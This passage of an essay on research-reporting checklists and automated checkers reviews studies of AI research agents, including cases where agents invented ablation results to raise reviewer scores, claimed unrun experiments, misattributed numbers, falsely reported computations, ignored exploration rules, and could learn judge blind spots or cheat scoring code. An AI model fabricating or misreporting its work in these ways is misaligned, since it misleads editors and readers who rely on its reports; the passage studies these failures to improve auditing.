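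This arrangement reached an F1 score of 0.822, which rose to 0.893 when experts chose the sentences. In a trial on ten articles and ten questions, GPT-5 scored 0.476 when it answered from the full text and 0.591 when it first found the relevant sentences itself. Ten articles are too few for a precise comparison, but the gap suggests that GPT-5 had more trouble finding the evidence than judging it.

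Jiang and colleagues also argue that a correct verdict is of little use if the quoted passage doesn't support it, because the author or editor can't act on it. They suggest that submitted checklists could help train future checkers if authors entered the relevant quotation instead of a page number. Quotations would also make false entries easier for an editor to spot, for example if the sentence beside "allocation concealment" was about something else.

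### Models that help authors with the form

Authors can use the same technology before they submit. In 2024, NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference with a compulsory checklist, offered them an assistant based on GPT-4, an early model by today's standards. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes how it worked. For each of the 15 checklist questions, GPT-4 received the paper, the author's answer and justification, and the conference's guidance. It returned comments and a score, which only the authors saw.

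Authors made 234 submissions to the assistant, including repeats, and returned 78 responses to a follow-up survey. Over 70% of respondents found the assistant useful. Of the 52 who described problems, 20 said it was inaccurate, often because it asked for information already in the paper, and 14 said it was too strict. The assistant told every author to improve at least eight of the 15 answers, and most authors to improve 12 or more. Authors can't tell serious gaps from trivial ones when nearly every answer gets a warning.

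In 40 cases, authors submitted the same paper twice, and more than half of the justifications they changed became at least twice as long. In survey responses, 14 authors planned to improve their justifications, while only six planned to add details about their experiments, data or computing. Authors seem to have worked more on the form than on the paper, though some of the longer justifications may have directed reviewers to information they would otherwise have missed. Goldberg and colleagues also found that invented justifications could raise the assistant's scores.

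*CheckSupport* (Tripathi, Enwerem and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that chooses a checklist for a manuscript and completes it from the text, item by item, in about 12 seconds on an ordinary computer. It can also answer that the information is absent. Its entries matched those of experts for 88% of items. However, the test covered papers on AI in radiology and two checklists for studies of language models, so it doesn't show how well the tool would work with CONSORT or PRISMA. The paper also gives no separate figures for sensitivity and specificity, and the other studies show how much an overall accuracy figure can leave out.

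Automating the form may also remove one of its benefits. An author who fills it in herself has to read each item, and may remember something that the manuscript gets wrong. Software that works only from the manuscript can't compare it with what happened in the study.

### Checking claims against artefacts

The tools described so far all compare a paper with a checklist, or a completed checklist with the paper. An artefact check compares a claim with another record of the work, such as the code that produced a table. It can expose a false statement even if the statement is complete and clearly written.

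Machine-learning research suits this kind of check because much of the work is done on a computer, where someone else can repeat it. In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) audited all 36 papers accepted by the STAI-X conference before the papers were published. For every table and figure with experimental results, each paper's authors declared which command would reproduce it, how long the command would take, how closely the output should match and whether the data were available. AI agents then looked for the code, ran what they could in 30 minutes per result and compared the output with the paper. A second agent reviewed each finding, and people decided which problems to raise with the authors.

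The agents examined 133 tables and figures and got new output for 48. For most of the other 85, the lack of output was not the authors' fault, since an experiment that takes days can't finish in half an hour. After human review, the conference contacted authors about 20 issues in ten papers, 14 of which concerned missing code. One paper listed several scripts as available that were not in its files, which a check of the text alone would have missed.

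All ten teams updated their code, and the reviewers eventually closed all 20 issues, though this does not mean that the agents reproduced the results. The reviewers closed six issues after confirming that the missing code had arrived, without running the full experiment. Limits on time or computing prevented a full check of 68 of the 133 results, slightly more than half.

Agents make mistakes in artefact checks too. In one paper, an agent reported that a calculation was missing, but a human reviewer found it elsewhere in the code. When Dong and colleagues ran the first audit three more times on the ten papers with issues, the agents flagged 22, 25 and 21 of the 39 results as needing action from authors. Dong and colleagues also cite a test on social science papers in which agents sometimes copied a number from the paper when they lacked the files to reproduce it.

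The authors' declarations affected what the agents found. The agents asked for action in 68 of 117 assessments when the checklists were completed and in 84 of 117 when they were blank. Some of this difference is desirable, because an author who explains that the data are private shouldn't be asked for them. But for one paper, the authors had said that a table should be assembled from saved results, and all three agents with the completed checklist assembled it that way. An agent with a blank checklist looked further and found that the code used a different threshold from the paper's. An auditor, human or AI, can miss faults by checking only what the authors point to.

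Some checks don't need a language model. In *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation*, Nam, Jeong and Kim (2026) propose deterministic checks for medical papers written with a model's help. Each check is a short program that applies a fixed rule and always gives the same answer for the same input. For example, one adds up the patients at each stage of a study, and another compares the numbers in the text with the tables the analysis produced. If a check fails, drafting stops until someone deals with the problem.

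Nam and colleagues planted 27 defects in test documents, one at a time. The programs caught all 27, and a language model asked to find every problem caught 11. The comparison favors the programs, because each defect was a kind that one of them was written to detect. The model also saw only the manuscript, and some defects were in the analysis code or the reference file. Fourteen of the defects concerned writing style or code, and the model found nine of the other 13. The team did not run its tests for invented references and wrong author names, which require an online search.

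The programs are more impressive at tracing numbers. Of the 136 numerical claims in the three demonstration papers, 74 matched a value in the stored results exactly, 48 matched in part, for instance after rounding, and 14 could not be traced. A reader can then concentrate on those 14. Nam and colleagues also think a program can settle whether a paper covers a reporting guideline, since, in their view, the paper either addresses an item or does not. That is too optimistic for items on which trained human raters often disagree.

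### What a perfect text checker would still not know

A future model with 100% sensitivity and specificity that always quoted the right passage would still mark allocation concealment as reported in the knee trial's paper, even if the random list had hung on the office wall. When it marked concealment as missing, the result would be just as easy to misread, since every cancer trial that Soares and colleagues studied had concealed the allocation, whether or not the paper mentioned it.

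A model given only the paper would also miss an undeclared change of the main outcome. If an editor gave it the dated protocol too, it could look for the change, and the comparison might take much less time than it took Goldacre and colleagues.

The artefact an editor needs depends on the claim. Rerunning the knee trial's analysis could show that the figure of 75% follows from the spreadsheet and that the spreadsheet leaves out 20 patients, but not whether a nurse had sent frail patients home until the next place on the list was for the old drug. To check that, the editor would need a record made during enrolment, such as a central office's log showing that staff registered each patient before they learned the assignment.

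## What required elements can secure in research by AI agents

In October 2025, Stanford University and Together AI held Agents4Science, a conference for papers whose first author was an AI system. Every submission had to include two completed checklists. One, adapted from the NeurIPS checklist, covered methods and ethics. On the other, authors stated how much of the work AI had done at each of four stages, from forming the hypothesis to writing the paper. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that the organisers received 315 submissions and rejected 62 as incomplete.

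The organisers then ran a program that searched the web for every reference in the other 253 papers. In 142 papers (56%), the program found no match for at least one reference, which it flagged as possibly invented. Some flagged references may be real works that the search missed. Even so, completing two checklists evidently did not keep doubtful references out of these papers, although references are among the easiest parts of a paper to check. Bianchi and colleagues describe no similar check of the checklist answers.

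Three language models reviewed the 253 papers, and human experts read the 79 that scored highest. Gemini 2.5 Pro called one of these papers "technically flawless", but the human reviewer suspected that the authors had left experiments unfinished or shown only the positive results.

### Invented experiments and an honest failure

A request for a missing element can lead an agent to invent it. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes a published machine-learning paper and its code, tries to improve the method, and writes up the result. During drafting, an AI reviewer criticised the manuscript and a writing agent revised it. When the reviewer asked for more ablation studies, which remove one part of a method to see how much it contributes, the agent often made up results for studies it had never run, and the review score then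 went up.

The team told the agent not to invent results, but it still tended to do so unless they also gave it a detailed, structured summary of its experiments. Even with both measures, at least two of the three finished papers described side experiments that never took place. One of the researchers had judged these three papers the best of 18. On one topic, an automated reviewer had given two other papers higher scores, but the team found more invented numbers and claims in them.

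Jr. AI Scientist ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, whose papers failed for a different reason. They gave it the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to computing hardware. It handled all the engineering, including debugging machines, running hundreds of experiments and writing code to reproduce every result.

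The original authors then reviewed the agent's two papers and gave them scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One reviewer called the choice of experiments "bizarre". The other objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no such signal could work.

Kirgis and colleagues read the code and logs and found no sign that the agent had hidden or misrepresented results to make a paper more convincing. Helper agents had misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught all five. These papers would therefore have met requirements for shared code, reproducible results and openly stated limitations. They broke only a trivial rule, the nine-page limit, by running onto a tenth page. NeurIPS would have rejected them for this without review, although they deserved rejection for other reasons.

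Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and the reviewers had already answered the same questions in their own way. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced many of the same weaknesses.

### Agents that knew the conditions in advance

The newest measurement covers far more papers. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, to suggest follow-ups to 15 of their own papers and to state the conditions a successful follow-up would have to meet. These conditions covered the honesty of the work, the completeness of the paper and code, and the strength of the result. Nine agents attempted each follow-up, with no time limit and with all the conditions given to them beforehand.

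None of the 135 submissions met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. The most common faults were claims of work the agent had not done, numbers that did not match the agent's own records, and mismatches between the paper and the code. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 submissions, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed it.

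The figure of 114 depends on how the team scored the papers. A submission failed if it missed a single condition, so more submissions would have failed under a longer list of conditions. The judge was a language model, GPT-6 Astra, which was also the best-scoring agent. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) regraded 30 of the submissions with a judge from another company, which passed twice as many as GPT-6 Astra had. But even if passes doubled across the whole set, fewer than a third of the submissions would have passed.

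Alfaqeeh and colleagues also had people trace 256 numerical claims from 18 submissions back to the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. A program looking for invented numbers would therefore miss most of the errors. A check of whether a number appears anywhere in the files accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed ones. These results cover only numbers, so they don't contradict Lee and colleagues' finding that agents claimed work they never did.

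These results look much worse than those of Kirgis and colleagues, who looked for deception in two papers. This is partly because the integrity check in *Into the Unknown* also failed a paper for careless mismatches, which an agent can produce without trying to make the result look better.

### What an item is worth when text is cheap

The presence of a required item should raise an editor's confidence only if sound papers contain it more often than unsound ones. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

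belief after = (belief before × share of sound papers with the item) ÷ (share of all papers with the item)

Suppose an editor thinks a paper has a 50% chance of being sound, and a required item appears in 90% of sound papers and 50% of unsound ones. The item then has a 70% chance of appearing in the paper. If the editor finds it, the chance that the paper is sound rises to (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ 0.7, or 64%. The table compares this with two other cases. All the numbers are illustrative.

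| What the editor looks for | Sound papers that have it | Unsound papers that have it | Belief if present | Belief if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An item that careless authors often omit | 90% | 50% | 64% | 17% |
| An item that any author can produce at no cost | 99% | 99% | 50% | 50% |
| A passed check against records of the work | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |

A checklist item keeps some value when humans write the paper, because people who ran an unsound study may not know what to write or may be unwilling to lie. A language model with the checklist can write a suitable sentence for every item in seconds, whether or not anyone did the work. As more unsound papers include the item, the situation in the first row of the table becomes the one in the second.

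Adding more items doesn't solve this. Five independent items of the first kind would raise the editor's belief from 50% to 95%, but any number of the second kind would leave it at 50%.

The chance that a passing paper is sound also depends on how many submissions are sound to begin with. If only 10% are, half the papers that pass a check of the third kind will still be unsound. An editor receiving papers from agents like those in *Into the Unknown* might reasonably assume a rate that low.

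None of these studies measured the shares for real papers by agents. Agents still break some formal rules, as the two overlong papers and the 62 incomplete submissions show, so a formal check removes some careless work. It will remove less as agents get better at following instructions, even if their research doesn't improve.

### Which findings about human authors carry over

Editors learn little about human authors from checklists, but they may learn more about agents, because some of the findings behind that conclusion apply to agents better than others.

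Readers can't judge from a paper alone how the work was done, whether a person or an agent did it. Ziming Luo, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Nihar Shah tested this for agents in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) by asking a language model to find four kinds of fault in research by AI systems, such as letting test data leak into training or picking the best result afterwards. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports that the model was right 53.7% of the time when given only the manuscript, where guessing would have been right about half the time, and 81.5% of the time with logs and code. The sample covered two systems and included faults that the researchers had induced, so accuracy on ordinary submissions could differ.

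Human authors may have used a good method without describing it, and similarly, an agent's number can be correct even if a check doesn't confirm it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that confirms a number only when the surrounding text points to the right source. People agreed with 78 of the 85 confirmations they checked. But the program confirmed only about a quarter of the numbers it examined, and people could trace most of the rest in both of the samples they labelled. An editor who treated every unconfirmed number as false would reject more good numbers than bad ones. A missing description of a method may still be a worse sign from an agent than from a person, because there is little reason for an agent given the checklist to leave anything out.

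Readers can usually believe a clinical trial team's detailed description of a method, such as its account of its central office, because papers and protocols seldom contradict each other. They shouldn't give the same credit to an agent's "we repeated the analysis five times". *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) identifies ten responses, all confirmed by two experts, in which models stated that a computation had run and returned a result when it had not. The search looked for particular wordings, so it shows that models do this but not how often. The invented ablation studies and the failures in *Into the Unknown* are further reasons for doubt.

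Editors can't expect the same benefit from requiring answers from AI agents as from human authors. Authors who admitted in the Nature journals that they had not blinded or randomised knew what they had done, and they were allowed to answer "no". When an AI reviewer was just as insistent in asking Jr. AI Scientist for ablation studies, the agent fabricated them. The outcome probably depends on whether the agent has an accurate record to work from and whether it can admit a gap without being penalised.

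### Where agents are easier to check

Unlike authors who first see a checklist at submission, an agent can receive it before starting work, when it can still save a plan, keep test data separate or run the required comparison. It is unclear how much this helps. The agents in *Into the Unknown* had the conditions from the start and most still failed, but there was no comparison group to show whether agents without the conditions would have done worse. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agent acknowledged rules about how long to explore ideas before settling on one, but later ignored them. In one run it planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five.

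Software can enforce some rules that an agent forgets. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote 166 machine-learning papers without human help. The system splits each study into ordered steps, gives them to the agent one at a time, and checks that it has produced the required output for each. This gives the system much closer control over the agent than a hospital has over a nurse with an envelope.

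Agents can also leave much better records than people. A log can record every command an agent ran, in order, including the analyses it later dropped, while a trial protocol records only plans. Comparing a paper with these records can also be quick. Lee and colleagues needed 63 hours to evaluate 135 submissions, about 28 minutes each, which is less time than people needed to check the outcomes of a medical trial.

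The log has to come from software that the agent can't edit, because an agent that keeps its own log can write a false entry as easily as a false sentence in the paper.

Finally, someone else can often rerun the whole analysis, as the conference code audit did for some of its papers. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes an audit that reruns an agent's solution to verify the reported score, looks for code that cheats the scoring program, compares the methods section with the code and looks up the references. The narrower audit in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) compared function names, settings, citations and reported metrics with the source files and found no substantive mismatch, but it does not replace a separate audit of the report's claims.

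Records help human reviewers too. Volunteers reviewed 140 of the FARS papers and had to compare the agent's claims with its code, logs and raw output. They reported integrity problems in 39 papers (28%). Some problems, such as contradictory numbers in a table and the text, were visible in the paper alone, but others were not. Of the 282 reviews, 22 described invented methods or comparisons, and 21 described results that were fabricated or impossible to verify. FARS was supposed to check its numbers against its own files before finishing each paper, so a system's internal checks can't replace an outside audit.

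Tang and colleagues write that the audit "reliably" exposed such failures. Their data can't show this, because nobody knows how many the reviewers missed. (Two of the system's developers are also on the list of reviewers.)

### Where agents are harder to trust

Developers can train or select agents using the same scores that editors use to judge papers. This may lead agents to invent experiments, as Jr. AI Scientist did on a small scale. Nobody trained it to do so, but it revised drafts in response to reviews, and inventing an experiment was an easy way to satisfy the reviewer. Training that rewards a checklist score would favour the same shortcut whenever describing an experiment raises the score as much as running it.

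Rewarding agents for passing checks against records would be safer, though not completely safe, because doing the work is often the simplest way to pass. Lee and colleagues offer their benchmark as a way to train better agents. An agent trained on it might learn to keep its paper consistent with its logs, or it might learn what the judge overlooks. To tell which it had learned, editors would need some checks that weren't used in training.

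Developers can also make repeated attempts when papers are cheap to produce. A FARS paper cost about $1,120, far less than a clinical trial. In the illustrative check, 90% of sound papers and 10% of unsound ones pass. If a developer submits ten versions of an unsound project and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. With ten versions, a sound project would almost certainly pass. An editor who sees only the successful version, and who started with a 50% belief that the project was sound, should then raise that belief to about 61%, instead of the 90% that a single submission would justify. Kirgis and colleagues make a similar point about developers who announce the papers that conferences accept and never mention the rejections. Registering every attempt before it starts would expose the failed ones, as trial registers are meant to do for unpublished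 trials.

Editors who use a language model as the checker take on a further risk. An automated reviewer gave the FARS papers an average of 5.0 out of 10, while human reviewers with access to the records gave them 3.2. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* also cites an experiment in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers. That was the highest rate among several set-ups, and a real conference would not necessarily accept so many. But an agent that can consult the same kind of reviewer can keep revising the text until it passes.

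### A checklist for disclosing AI use

Zabaleta and Lin (2026) avoid promising too much for *PRISMA-LLM*, their proposed 16-item checklist for systematic reviews in which AI did part of the work. Review authors would report which model and version they used, what instructions they gave it, how much of its output people checked, and what errors they found. They would also give more technical detail for more complex systems, which range from off-the-shelf software to teams of agents.

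Zabaleta and Lin write that PRISMA-LLM is not meant to certify the quality or safety of an AI workflow. They also distinguish complexity from risk, since a simple product that discards studies on its own can do more damage than an elaborate system that only drafts text for people to check. PRISMA-LLM is not an official extension of PRISMA, and its developers have not yet tested it with users or put it through a formal consensus process.

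If a paper discloses that people checked 10% of the studies an AI system excluded, readers know that nobody checked the other 90%. They can't tell from this disclosure whether the exclusions were right. They would need the list of excluded studies to judge that, and preferably the logs that the proposal asks authors to share where law and ethics allow.

### An agent's analysis with five required elements

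Suppose a hospital gives an agent the records of 1,000 patients who had knee surgery, 500 on a new painkiller and 500 on the old one, and asks whether patients on the new drug were more likely to walk unaided after six weeks. Doctors chose which drug each patient received, so the patients were not randomised. A journal will consider the agent's paper only if it contains five elements.

| Required element | What its presence shows | Artefact that would test it |
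|---|---|---|
| A plan made before the agent saw the outcomes | The paper contains a plan | A time-stamped copy that the agent couldn't alter, and the log entry for when it first opened the outcome data |
| The number of patients left out, with reasons | The paper gives a number and a reason | The original records and the code, which a checker can rerun to count the patients |
| The main result, with its uncertainty | The paper gives an estimate and a range | The output of the planned analysis, matched to that particular run |
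| A second analysis by another method | The paper describes one | The log entry and output file for the second analysis |
| Limitations, including other explanations | The paper names some | Records of why doctors chose each drug, which the agent may not have |

The agent submits a paper with all five required elements. The paper reports that 78% of patients on the new drug could walk unaided, compared with 71% on the old one. It also reports that it excluded no patients and that a second method gave a similar answer. An editor who checks for the elements would send the paper to reviewers.

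A checker with the artefacts would find a different result. The saved plan includes every patient, and rerunning that analysis shows that 360 of 500 patients on the new drug (72%) could walk unaided, against 355 of 500 (71%) on the old one. The 78% comes from another run, in which the agent left out 100 patients who had stopped taking the new drug, and 312 of the remaining 400 could walk unaided. A program that only searched the files for "78%" would find it and approve the number. The log contains no run of the second method.

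The checker can reject the result without knowing whether the agent confused two files or chose the better number. The log may also show that the agent ran a dozen analyses and mentioned only two, which the paper alone would not reveal.

Suppose the agent had made none of these mistakes, and the planned analysis of all 1,000 patients had given 78% and 71%. The plan, the patient numbers, the main result and the second analysis would all pass, and anyone who reran the code would get the same answer. The new drug could still be useless if doctors had tended to give it to fitter patients. The agent might mention this among the study's limitations, but that wouldn't show how large the problem was.

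Jr. AI Scientist made a comparable error while trying to improve a method for telling familiar kinds of image from unfamiliar ones. Its code adjusted each batch of images using that batch's own statistics, but each batch contained only familiar or only unfamiliar images, so the adjustment itself helped to separate them. Rerunning the code would have reproduced the improvement. Miyai and colleagues recognised the mistake because they knew how researchers in the field arrange their data. The hospital would likewise need someone who knows how its doctors prescribe, and might have to randomise the next 1,000 patients to get a reliable answer.
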